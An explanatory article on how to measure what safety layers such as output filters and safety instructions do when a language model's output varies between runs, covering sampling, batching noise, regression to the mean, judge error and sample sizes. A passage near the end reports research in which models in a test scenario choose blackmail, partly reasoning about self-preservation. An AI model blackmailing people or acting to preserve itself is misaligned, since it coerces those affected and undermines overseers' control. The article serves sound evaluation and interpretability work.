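# Measuring what a safety layer does when the model's output changes on every run

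## Sampled generators, safety layers and the question an ablation asks

Companies that deploy generative AI models usually surround them with filters, rewriting steps and standing instructions meant to keep harmful output from reaching the public. Each removable part is called a safety layer (unrelated to the layers of a neural network). The obvious way to find out what a safety layer does is ablation, which means removing the layer and seeing what changes. This is easy with ordinary software, because the same input gives the same output every time. But a generative model picks its output partly at random, so two runs can produce different outputs even when nothing has been changed between them.

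Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service chatbot. A language model, the generator, drafts a reply to each message, and the draft is called a candidate until the system delivers it. An output filter checks every candidate for other people's personal data. If it finds none, the customer receives the candidate. Otherwise, the customer receives a fixed message promising that a member of staff will get in touch. A customer writes that a parcel went to the flat next door and asks who took it in. Some candidates explain how to open an enquiry, and some give the neighbour's name and phone number. The shop wants to know how much the filter helps.

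### How a language model draws its output

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model generates a reply. The neural network uses the prompt and the reply so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampler then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The system appends the token to the text and repeats the process until the sampler draws a special end token.

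The probabilities begin as scores, or logits, one per token. A function called the softmax converts them:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(\ell_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\ell_j/\tau)}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $\tau$ is the temperature, which controls how evenly the probability is spread across tokens. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0. The top token has a probability of about 67% at temperature 1, 87% at temperature 0.5 and 51% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, its probability approaches 100%. Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before the draw, keeping either the *k* most likely ones (top-k sampling) or the most likely ones up to a set total probability (top-p sampling).

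Because the network conditions each token on all the text before it, an early draw affects everything that follows. Chatzi and colleagues show this with a model that names blue as its favourite colour and goes on to mention the sea. When the model continues from the same opening with fresh draws, it instead thanks the user for asking. In the shop's chatbot, a candidate that opens with an apology will probably end very differently from one that opens with "Your neighbour", even if the openings were about equally likely.

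Most of the randomness in a diffusion image generator comes from its starting point, a grid of pure noise. The generator removes the noise over many steps, guided by the prompt, until a picture remains. A different starting grid gives a different picture for the same prompt.

Fixing the seed or setting the temperature to zero may not make a model's replies repeatable. The seed is the starting number that an algorithm expands into a long sequence that looks random, so the same seed should give the same reply. But according to Microsoft's developer guide *Reproducible output*, replies can still vary when the seed and the reported system configuration are identical. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, notes that temperature zero makes a model only approximately deterministic, and that different settings give different distributions and so amount to different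 models. If a chatbot serves customers at temperature 1, testing its safety filter at temperature 0 therefore tests the filter on a different model.

Some providers have also removed sampling controls. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide* for developers, Claude Opus 5 returns an error if a request sets temperature, top-k or top-p to anything but the default. Users quote a similar error for temperature in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum. In another thread, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, users report that OpenAI has marked the seed as deprecated in one of its interfaces and left it out of another. Forum posts are weak evidence about policy, but anyone testing such a model from outside should plan on random output.

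### Where safety layers act

Safety layers can act in four positions, and the position decides which methods of measurement are valid later on.

Some safety layers act before generation. An input filter checks the prompt and can stop it. *NeuroFilter* (2026), which proposes an input filter for privacy, gives a practical reason to filter at this stage, which is that the filter can intercept an attack before the system does any computation for a response. A safety instruction also acts before generation. The operator places it ahead of the customer's message, for instance as an order never to disclose details about third parties. An input filter leaves the generator's probabilities unchanged on every prompt it lets through, whereas an instruction becomes part of the text the network conditions on and can shift the probability of every token in the reply.

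Some safety layers act on a finished candidate. The shop's output filter is one, and so is a rewriter, which might delete the phone number and pass on the rest. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes the usual production arrangement as a prompt filter before the main model and a response filter after it, each needing its own pass through a separate guard model. A response filter runs after the candidate has been sampled, so it can withhold the candidate but cannot influence how the generator wrote it.

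Some systems run the safety layer in a loop, blocking a candidate and then generating another. Anthropic offers a similar arrangement. When the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Opus 5 refuse a request, the developer can have the system automatically rerun it on another model, Claude Opus 4.8. This kind of layer triggers new random draws, and the number of draws depends on what it blocks.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards), separates out those that work on the model's hidden states or gradients while it is running. One of them, JBShield, analyses how the internal states differ between jailbreak prompts and harmless ones. *Safety Beyond the Interface* favours this approach because external filters cannot detect what happens inside the model. Constrained decoding is closely related. The tools that *A Different Approach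 to AI Safety* (2025) lists under this heading limit the output to set patterns or options while the model is generating it. A decoding constraint changes the probabilities from which the output is sampled, while a detector that only reads internal states leaves them unchanged until it intervenes.

The shop's filter determines what happens to a text the model has already generated, while a safety instruction influences which text the model generates. This difference matters a lot when comparing the system with and without the layer.

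### What "without the layer" means

Ablation means removing or neutralising one part of a system to measure what that part contributes. Researchers who ablate a component inside a neural network must choose what replaces its output. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists several options: zero, the output's average, its value on a different input, or the constant that harms the model's performance least. Even zero may not have a neutral effect on the rest of the network.

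The same choice comes up with the shop's filter. Without it, something still has to happen to each candidate, and the natural choice is to send it straight to the customer. If the shop would actually have put a human reviewer in the filter's place, the comparison and the answer both change. In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) states the general rule that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause.

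Holland's paper also supplies the standard way to state the causal question, in terms of potential outcomes. Each unit, such as one customer message on one occasion, has two potential outcomes. $Y^{1}$ is what the system would deliver with the layer in place, and $Y^{0}$ is what it would deliver on the same input without the layer. The layer's causal effect on that unit is the difference between the two. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit, which Holland calls the fundamental problem of causal inference.

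Holland's light switch illustration fits the chatbot well. Someone who flicks a switch to learn what it does feels sure of both outcomes, lit and unlit, because they assume the room otherwise behaves the same from one moment to the next. If the light has been flickering for no apparent reason, one flick of the switch proves little. Deterministic software is like the steady light, so engineers can reasonably test a part by running the software once with it and once without. A sampled generator is like the flickering light, because its output can change between runs even when nothing else does. Holland's other solution is statistical, and estimates the average effect over many units instead of the effect on a single one.

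### Does a single response have a counterfactual?

Researchers disagree on whether the single-unit question has a definite answer for a language model. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) distinguish interventions from counterfactuals, which the literature tends to conflate. An intervention alters the model so that researchers can sample new, unrelated outputs from it, while a counterfactual is what one particular output would have been under the alteration. They argue that determining a counterfactual requires specifying exactly how the sampler turns probabilities and random noise into a token, because two mechanisms can match on every distribution and still differ on individual cases. Chatzi and colleagues agree, and they replay the original noise after the change.

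Beckers thinks this requires too much. If the draw is truly random, the model's reply to one prompt carries no information about what it would have replied to a different one. The answer to "what would it have said?" is then a distribution, which anyone can sample by running the model on the changed prompt. In his view, replaying the noise favors replies close to the original. This suits some purposes but hinders others, such as searching for small prompt changes that would have changed the answer.

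*A counterexample to the potential outcomes model for causal inference* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, includes an exchange in which one of the two correspondents, Vickers, imagines that everyone tosses two coins and is executed if either lands heads. His intervention takes one coin away, which lowers the chance of death from 75% to 50%. If the remaining coin lands the same way with and without the intervention, the intervention saves 25% of people and kills nobody who would otherwise have lived. If the remaining coin gets a fresh toss, 37.5% of people go from death to survival and 12.5% go from survival to death. The net change is 25 percentage points in both cases, but how many people the intervention saves and kills depends entirely on an assumption about the coin that no experiment on these people could check.

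The problem is milder for the shop's output filter, because the blocked candidate may still be in a log. A safety instruction leaves no such record, since the generator never wrote the reply it would have written without the instruction. The problem does not affect the average in either case, and neither camp disputes this. Ravfogel and colleagues themselves say that the exact sampling mechanism does not matter for questions about interventions, which only require the distributions to match.

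### The total effect

The total effect of a safety layer is therefore best defined as a difference between two distributions of delivered outcomes: one for the whole system with the layer, one for the whole system without it. *Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook, allows for this case explicitly. Its authors imagine a patient with a 90% chance of dying if treated and a 10% chance if untreated, so that each potential outcome is a probability where the simpler theory has a fixed fact. For a prompt $x$ and a harmful outcome such as a leak of personal data, the total effect is

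$$TE(x) = P(Y^{1} = \text{leak} \mid x) - P(Y^{0} = \text{leak} \mid x)$$

A negative value means the layer reduces leaks. Averaging $TE(x)$ over the prompts that customers send gives the total effect for the shop's traffic.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 candidates for the parcel question leak the neighbour's details. Suppose also that the filter blocks 8 of those 10, as well as 3 of the 90 harmless candidates.

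| Delivered to the customer | Without the filter | With the filter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply that leaks personal data | 10% | 2% | −8 |
| Harmless reply | 90% | 87% | −3 |
| Fixed message | 0% | 11% | +11 |

The total effect on leaks is −8 percentage points. The other two rows are also part of the comparison, because a filter that blocked everything would reduce leaks by 10 points but make the chatbot useless.

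Researchers who ablate parts of a network, as in *Successor Heads* (2023), distinguish a component's direct effect on the output from its indirect effect through other components downstream. The total effect includes both. For a safety layer, the total effect likewise includes every way the layer changes what people receive, including through any further drafts triggered by a block.

An effect estimate also needs a stated scale, either a difference or a ratio. The shop's filter cuts leaks by 8 percentage points, or by a factor of five. If only 10 candidates in a million leaked, an equally effective filter would still cut leaks by a factor of five but would prevent just 8 per million. *Causal Inference* gives the example of a treatment that raises a risk from 1 in a million to 3 in a million, which is a ratio of 3 and a difference of 0.000002. The ratio measures the layer's effect relative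 to the starting rate. Multiplying the difference by the volume of traffic gives the number of leaks the shop avoids.

Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. The same textbook has a table of twenty people, ten of whom would die if everyone were treated and ten if no one were. The average effect is zero, even though the treatment would kill six people and save six others. A safety instruction could similarly make leaks rarer on questions about parcels and more common on questions about refunds, which is a reason to look at $TE(x)$ for separate kinds of prompt before averaging it over all of them.

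## How rerunning the model confounds the comparison

The simplest way to estimate a layer's total effect is to run each test prompt once with the layer and once without it, then compare the two verdicts. But if the verdict is "leak" without the shop's filter and "no leak" with it, the filter may have blocked a leak, or the model may have produced a harmless candidate in the run with the filter, leaving it nothing to block.

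### Why the same prompt gives different outputs

At any temperature above zero, the sampler causes far more of the variation in replies than the other sources of randomness in serving do, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). Those other sources are why replies can still vary at temperature zero.

A model's output can change between runs partly because computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A neural network computes its token scores from a huge number of such sums. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the reply depends on which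 token is chosen.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), Horace He argues that the changing order comes mainly from batching and not, as is often said, from the parallel parts of a graphics chip finishing at unpredictable times. A server processes several users' requests together, and its kernels (the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip) split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can't see or control.

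He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to the large open model Qwen3-235B at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When He switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions matched. These kernels are slower. In a speed test on a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds and the faster of two batch-invariant versions took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for another serving engine. A company that runs its own model can therefore remove this source of variation, while a customer of a hosted model depends on the provider to do so.

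Providers also change their models without telling anyone. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) every hour for more than four months. They requested a single token each time and tested whether the token probabilities had shifted. They detected nine likely changes on 14 endpoints run by Fireworks (2.2 per endpoint per year) and eleven on 71 endpoints run by Chutes (0.8 per endpoint per year). The test does not identify the cause of a change or show whether the change affected safety.

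Some known changes to deployed models clearly could have confounded such a comparison. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on X with altered standing instructions. It also cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone detected them and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak.

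### Noise in a one-run table

Suppose a model answers a prompt unsafely 30% of the time. The chance that the first run is unsafe and the second safe is 0.3 × 0.7 = 21%, and the reverse is equally likely, so two runs disagree 42% of the time even when no layer has changed. If an ablation runs the prompt once with a layer and once without it, and the layer does nothing, half of these disagreements would look like harm the layer prevented and half like harm it caused.

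This kind of error has no preferred direction, so it tends to cancel in totals over many prompts or many draws, but it remains in individual examples. Anyone who searches the table for prompts where the layer "worked" will find some, even if the layer does nothing.

### Regression to the mean

Selecting prompts by their first result turns this noise into bias. For example, suppose a test set has 1,000 prompts, of which 100 fail half the time and 900 never fail. One run finds about 50 failures. The developers then add a layer that has no effect and, to save money, rerun only those 50 prompts. Each still fails half the time, so about 25 fail again, and the layer seems to have halved the failures. If they had rerun all 1,000 prompts, the 50 or so prompts that can fail but passed the first time would have added about 25 failures, and the total would have stayed at about 50.

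Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A group chosen for an extreme result on a noisy measurement will tend to score closer to the average the next time, because part of what made the result extreme was luck. If $p$ is a prompt's probability of failing on any one run, the expected share of first-run failures that fail again is

$$\frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]}$$

where $E$ denotes the average over all the prompts. In the example this is 0.025/0.05, or one half. If 50 prompts always failed and the other 950 never did, the ratio would be 1 and there would be no bias. If all 1,000 prompts failed 5% of the time, the ratio would be 0.05, and a useless layer would seem to remove 95% of failures. All three sets of prompts produce about 50 failures in a single run, so the first run alone cannot show how large the bias will be.

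Selecting the prompts that passed creates the opposite illusion. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench on the model Qwen 2.5 7B, first 5 times each and then, separately, 150 times each. The overall rate of unsafe responses barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one failure doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Of the 4,923 prompts with no failures in the first five runs, 790 (16%) failed at least once in the longer series. If a company had installed a new safety layer between the two series, it could easily have blamed the layer for the failures on those 790 prompts.

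Part of that increase comes from running more tests. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing at least once in 5 runs and a 78% chance in 150. So the number of prompts that ever failed is comparable between two arms only if both had the same number of runs.

Testers can still concentrate on difficult prompts if they choose them with one set of runs and then measure both arms on fresh runs, with enough runs in each arm. Both arms then regress equally toward the mean, and the difference between them is no longer biased.

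### Arms that run on different days

If the shop measures its chatbot without the filter on Monday and with it on Friday, and the provider updates the generator on Wednesday, the difference between the arms includes the effect of the update. Extra draws do not help, because they only make the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise. At the rate that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues measured for Fireworks, an endpoint has about a 4% chance of changing in any given week. The risk is small for one comparison but considerable for a series of them over a year.

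The simplest precaution is to alternate the arms, so that any change affects both about equally. Alternating also evens out server load, and therefore batch sizes, between the arms.

Testers can also check whether the model has changed. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues look for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely, which they call border inputs. At very low temperatures, even a tiny change to the model can alter which of the tied tokens appears. The earlier method needs token probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints available through the OpenRouter gateway return, but the border-input method needs only the output text. However, because the border-input method requires a low temperature, it does not suit models that reject temperature settings, such as Claude Opus 5.

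### How often refusals flip

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much safety verdicts vary when only the sampling changes. He gave 876 harmful prompts from the public BeaverTails dataset to four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A larger language model labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

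Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 runs. These runs varied both seed and temperature, whereas an ablation would normally hold the temperature fixed. With only the seed varying, 5–12% of prompts flipped at temperature 0 and 13–24% at temperature 1. A prompt counts as flipping if even one run differs from the rest, so the rates would rise with more runs. Some of the flips are only between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen merged these two labels, the average flip rate across the models fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

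For a table based on one run, the more useful number is how often a single run matches the majority verdict. Larsen reports 92.4% when the 20 runs are pooled across all temperatures. At a fixed temperature, the rate ranges from 97.7% at temperature 0 to 94.2% at temperature 1, but these figures are somewhat inflated because the majority comes from only five runs, including the one being tested.

If a single run matches the majority verdict 94.2% of the time, it differs on about 51 of the 876 prompts. On average, two runs disagree with each other on at least that many prompts and at most twice as many. A one-run ablation at temperature 1 would therefore show roughly 50 to 100 changed verdicts even if the layer did nothing. A real effect on 20 prompts would be very hard to detect among them.

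The instability also varies widely by topic. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 runs agree. By that standard, 89% of the 112 prompts about copyright were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. In a table of results by topic, the copyright row could therefore change a great deal from run to run while the self-harm row stayed about the same. All four models are small by current standards, and Larsen leaves open whether larger ones flip as often.

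### Errors by the judge

Some flips come from the judge, not the generator. Larsen also had a second model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, label the responses. On the 35,040 responses from two of the models, it agreed with the first judge 89% of the time. When he kept only the responses on which both judges agreed, the flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. He treats this drop of 9.3 percentage points as the most that judge error could account for, since some of the discarded responses were probably borderline themselves. That seems a little too confident, because two judges can make the same mistake.

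Larsen also argues that the flips at temperature 0 reflect real variation in the model, because the judge's label for Llama almost never changed (0.2% of cases) when the responses were identical. This shows that the judge is consistent, but it could still mislabel responses. A judge that mistakes one polite refusal for partial compliance but labels a slightly different one correctly will record a flip even though the model only changed its wording. The wording often changed at temperature 0, where only 73.4% of Llama's responses and 17.6% of Qwen 2.5's matched exactly across seeds.

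Errors by the judge also distort the average effect. In Broadwater and Broadwater's study, one researcher labelled 200 responses by hand, and the automatic judge agreed on 80% of them and caught 76% of the failures. Suppose the shop's judge also catches 76% of leaks, wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies and never flags the fixed message. Without the filter, 10% of replies leak and the judge flags 12.1%. With the filter, 2% leak and the judge flags 5.9%. The filter cuts leaks by a factor of five but appears to cut them by about half. Running more prompts would not correct this, but hand-checking a sample of the judge's labels in each arm would show how far to adjust the result.

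### What batching alone does to refusals

In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) isolated the effect of batching by keeping the prompt, model and temperature (zero) fixed and varying only how the server grouped requests. The first experiment covered three small models and paired safety prompts with ordinary questions about knowledge and reasoning. An automatic scorer found that 0.51% of safety labels changed with the batch, against 0.14% of labels on the ordinary questions. Taken at face value, these results suggested that batching disturbed refusals in particular.

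The evidence for that weakened on closer inspection. A reviewer checked 63 candidate changes by hand and found only 17 to be genuine. Most of the rest were scoring errors, for example on refusals that the model had only reworded. This lowered Kadadekar's estimate of the rate to about 0.16%, though that figure depends on one person's judgment. In an extension to 15 models, safety labels changed about as often as the others (a ratio of 0.94), and changes from compliance to refusal outnumbered the reverse by 159 to 81. The rate of safety changes ranged from zero to 2.39% across models, and the models whose text changed most under batching also had the highest rates.

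Kadadekar also tested the mechanism directly, on 55 cases chosen because the scorer had marked them as changing. Of these, 22 changed again with the standard kernels and none changed with batch-invariant kernels. The other 33 did not change again even with the standard kernels, whether by chance or because the software differed. Comparing the original 55 with the final 0 would have wrongly attributed those 33 to the batch-invariant kernels. Because Kadadekar also reran the cases with the standard kernels, the fair comparison is 22 against 0.

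Kadadekar's 0.16% is far below the 5–12% of prompts that Larsen saw flip at temperature 0, but the two studies measured different things. Larsen used larger models and only harmful prompts, and counted any disagreement among five runs on a three-way label. Kadadekar compared pairs of conditions, included many questions with clear answers, and removed scoring errors. A similar review by hand would probably show that some of Larsen's flips were scoring errors too.

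At Kadadekar's corrected rate, batching would change one or two verdicts in a one-run table of 1,000 prompts. That hardly matters for a filter that blocks hundreds of responses, but it matters a lot for a claim that a layer changed two refusals in 1,000, even if both arms ran at temperature 0.

### Whether to remove the variation

He and Thinking Machines Lab treat nondeterminism in serving as a bug that engineers should fix. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, respond that deterministic inference hides what evaluators most need to know. A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply, and a test at temperature 0 covers only one of them. If that reply is safe, the test records no risk, however likely unsafe replies are. A prompt with a 1% chance of an unsafe reply has about a 15% chance of producing at least one in 16 draws. Joshi and colleagues describe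 the values in two of their main tables as simulated, so their case depends more on their argument than on their data. But *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports a similar pattern: most prompts looked free of failures in a shallow test at temperature 0, but repeated runs of the same prompts exposed failures that test had missed.

The argument is strong in the shop's case. Suppose the most likely reply to the parcel question is a harmless explanation of how to open an enquiry. At temperature 0 the chatbot would give that reply every time, so the test would find no leaks in either arm and the filter's measured effect on leaks would be zero. At the temperature used for customers, the filter prevents 8 leaks in every 100 replies.

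None of this justifies keeping the variation that comes from batching. Joshi and colleagues distinguish deliberate sampling from numerical noise, and they want the distribution of outputs to be reproducible rather than each individual output. Batch-invariant kernels fit that aim because they make the token probabilities independent of the server's load while still allowing sampling at any temperature. They also make it easier to run both arms on the same random numbers, since otherwise a rounding difference could make the two replies diverge before the safety layer had done anything.

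## Rerunning both arms with many draws or shared draws

Testers can run the whole system in both arms and keep luck from distorting the comparison, either by running each prompt many times and averaging the results or by giving both arms the same random numbers so that luck affects them alike. Both methods estimate the total effect. Averaging works on any model a tester can query, while sharing random numbers requires control over the sampler but can take far fewer runs.

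### More draws or more prompts

Suppose the shop tests $n$ prompts and draws $k$ replies to each prompt in each arm. For every prompt it takes the leak rate with the layer minus the leak rate without it, and the average of these differences is its estimate of the total effect. The variance of that estimate has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{D}) = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{nk}$$

The between-prompt part, $\sigma_B^2$, is the variance of $TE(x)$ across prompts. The within-prompt part, $\sigma_W^2$, comes from the random draws. If a prompt's leak probability is $p_1$ with the layer and $p_0$ without it, the prompt contributes $p_1(1-p_1) + p_0(1-p_0)$, and $\sigma_W^2$ is the average of these contributions. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) derives a similar formula for the score of a single model. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two parts data noise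 and prediction noise.

The number of draws appears only in the second part, so extra draws can't reduce the first. Suppose that 20% of the shop's prompts leak half the time without the filter and a tenth of the time with it, and that the other 80% never leak. The average leak rate falls from 10% to 2%, as before. The formula gives these standard errors (the typical distance between the estimate and the true effect of −8 points):

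| Prompts | Draws per prompt in each arm | Runs per arm | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.0 |

A hundred thousand runs on 100 prompts give a worse estimate than a thousand runs on 1,000 prompts. On average, 20 of every 100 prompts in the shop's traffic can leak, but a sample of 100 may happen to include 15 or 25, and more draws from the same prompts don't correct that error.

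Extra draws are still worthwhile when good prompts are scarce and the within-prompt part is large. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem and different problems for each model, two models must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Using the same problems for both models lowers this to about 8 points, and also averaging many answers per problem lowers it to 2–4 points. Wang finds that the within-prompt part is usually the larger one when two similar models take the same test. However, all of this evidence comes from tests of whether answers are correct. A safety layer that matters on only a few prompts has a very uneven effect, which makes the between-prompt part larger. A small pilot with at least two draws per prompt in each arm would let the shop estimate both parts before deciding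 how to allocate its runs.

A common mistake is to run the whole test set five times and report the spread of the five totals as the margin of error. That spread reflects only the variation within prompts, because all five runs use the same prompts. Wang criticises the benchmark Terminal-Bench for this mistake. The spread would be the right margin only if the shop cared only about those exact prompts, which is rarely true of a safety test.

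Some errors don't shrink with more prompts or more draws. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) puts errors from the choice of temperature, model and scoring method in this group. If a different judge model would give a different answer, the shop has to try several judges and report how much the estimate varies.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

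Suppose the shop wants to detect a fall in harmful replies from 5% to 3%. It will accept a 5% chance of announcing an effect when there is none, and it wants an 80% chance of finding the effect if it is real. The standard formula for the number of prompts in each arm, with one run per prompt, is

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, \frac{p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)}{(p_0-p_1)^2}$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution's values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. With $p_0 = 0.05$ and $p_1 = 0.03$, each arm needs about 1,500 prompts. Detecting a fall from 5% to 4% would take about 6,700 per arm, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the difference. Using the same prompts in both arms reduces these numbers somewhat if the prompts that fail most without the layer also tend to fail most with it.

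The formula assumes that the prompts are independent. Running 150 prompts ten times each also makes 1,500 runs, but if every prompt either always fails or never fails, the nine extra runs of each prompt add no information. Twenty rewordings of the parcel question cause a similar problem because the model probably handles them all much the same way. Statisticians call such a group a cluster.

The bootstrap is a simple way to get a margin of error that allows for this. A program picks 1,000 prompts at random from the 1,000 in the test, with replacement, so some appear twice or more and others not at all. Each time it picks a prompt, it includes all of that prompt's draws from both arms. It computes the average difference, repeats the procedure several thousand times and reports the range of the middle 95% of the results. If it picked individual runs instead, it would treat ten runs of one prompt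 as ten different prompts, and the range would be too narrow. If the test contains clusters, the program should pick whole clusters.

The bootstrap works badly with only a few clusters. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that some benchmarks take their problems from just 2–10 sources, and that the bootstrap then understates the uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the usual plus-or-minus formula on tests with fewer than a few hundred items. For clustered questions, it uses a Bayesian model in which each task has its own success rate, varying around a common average.

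The bootstrap also fails when a test finds no failures, because every set of prompts it picks will have zero failures too, and the range runs from zero to zero. It is better to calculate the limit directly. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent runs is $(1-p)^{300}$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is just under 1%. So a tester who sees no failures in 300 runs can claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%. A system that fails once in 1,000 runs would pass the same test 74% of the time. The result is evidence about the layer's effect only if the arm without the layer did fail, since a layer can't prevent failures that would not have happened anyway.

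### Layers that act in only some runs

A filter that fires on one reply in a hundred doesn't change the other ninety-nine, so its average effect is small and hard to detect. The comparison can't be limited to runs in which the filter fired, because the arm without the filter has no such runs. Comparing the fired runs with every run in that arm would mean comparing replies selected for looking dangerous with ordinary ones.

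Grouping prompts by how often the layer fires avoids this problem, because the same prompts appear in both arms. Zhao, Long and colleagues (*VeriTrace*, 2026) did this with an AI agent that searches the web and writes research reports. A component called schema revision reorganises the agent's map of a topic when the evidence doesn't fit it. The researchers ran the full agent three times on each of 100 queries and counted how many of the three runs triggered a major revision. They then disabled all but two simple kinds of revision and compared the reports' quality scores.

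| Full runs that triggered a revision | Queries scored | Average loss without it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None of 3 | 72 | 0.92 |
| 1 of 3 | 15 | 1.52 |
| 2 or 3 of 3 | 9 | 4.61 |

The average loss over all queries was only 1.36 points, but the loss was much larger on the few that needed the component most.

The pattern fits a component that matters when it acts, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The last group has only nine queries. Losses also rose in the same way, from 1.20 to 2.82 to 4.87 points, when Zhao and colleagues removed a different component, which interprets new findings. They attribute this to revision depending on good interpretation. These queries may instead be harder and suffer more from damage to several parts of the agent, although removing a third component did not produce the same rise.

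Three runs are also too few to measure how often a component acts. A query that triggers a revision 20% of the time has a 51% chance of triggering none in three runs. The same three runs supplied both the groups and the baseline scores, so regression to the mean could distort the losses. Measuring the losses on fresh runs would prevent this.

### Branching from a fixed prefix

Long outputs are harder to compare across runs. If an agent takes fifty steps and a safety layer acts at step thirty, two independent runs will probably have diverged long before then, and the same situation may never recur. Testers can instead save everything up to step thirty, called the prefix, and run many continuations from there, some with the layer's action and some without.

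Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used branching to find out which sentences in a model's written reasoning affect its final answer. They chose ten maths problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations from the end of the sentence and 100 from just before it, so that the model wrote something else in its place.

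Often the model wrote much the same sentence again, which reveals little about whether the sentence mattered. The researchers therefore kept only the continuations whose replacement sentence differed in meaning, as judged by a program that compares sentences numerically. If $A$ is the final answer with the original sentence $S$ and $A'$ is the answer with a replacement $T$, their measure of importance is

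$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is zero when two distributions match and grows as they move apart. By this measure, sentences that set out a plan or reconsider an earlier step mattered more than sentences that carry out a calculation. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, had ranked calculations highest. Bogdan and colleagues argue that the older method misses how an early plan leads to later calculations, because it stops the model before it writes them.

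The KL divergence can't be negative, and two sets of 100 answers will differ a little by chance, so even a sentence with no effect tends to score above zero. Comparing two sets of continuations from the same arm would show how large the score gets by chance alone.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a test scenario in which some models resort to blackmail. They took 20 reasoning texts that led to blackmail from each of four models and again generated 100 continuations per sentence. When they removed a sentence, the model often made the same point later, so they kept regenerating until the point stayed out and counted the attempts. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail were harder to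 remove and had more effect.

They also compared two ways of adding a new thought, such as a doubt or an ethical concern, to the model's reasoning. They either inserted a sentence written by hand or copied from another text, or let the model generate many possible next sentences and picked one that expressed the thought. Inserted sentences usually had almost no effect on the blackmail rate, while the model's own sentences had larger effects and sometimes eliminated blackmail. In the text immediately after the change, the model ignored 24.5% of the handwritten sentences but only 11.4% of its own. The shares that changed its immediate plan were much closer, at 64.7% and 67.4%, so the advantage of the model's own sentences is clearer in the final decisions than in the next few lines.

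An ablation that edits text partway through a run gives a fairer comparison if the replacement is text the system itself could have produced. If a tester deletes a safety layer's warning from an agent's history and writes in a bland replacement, the model may react to the odd wording as well as to the missing warning.

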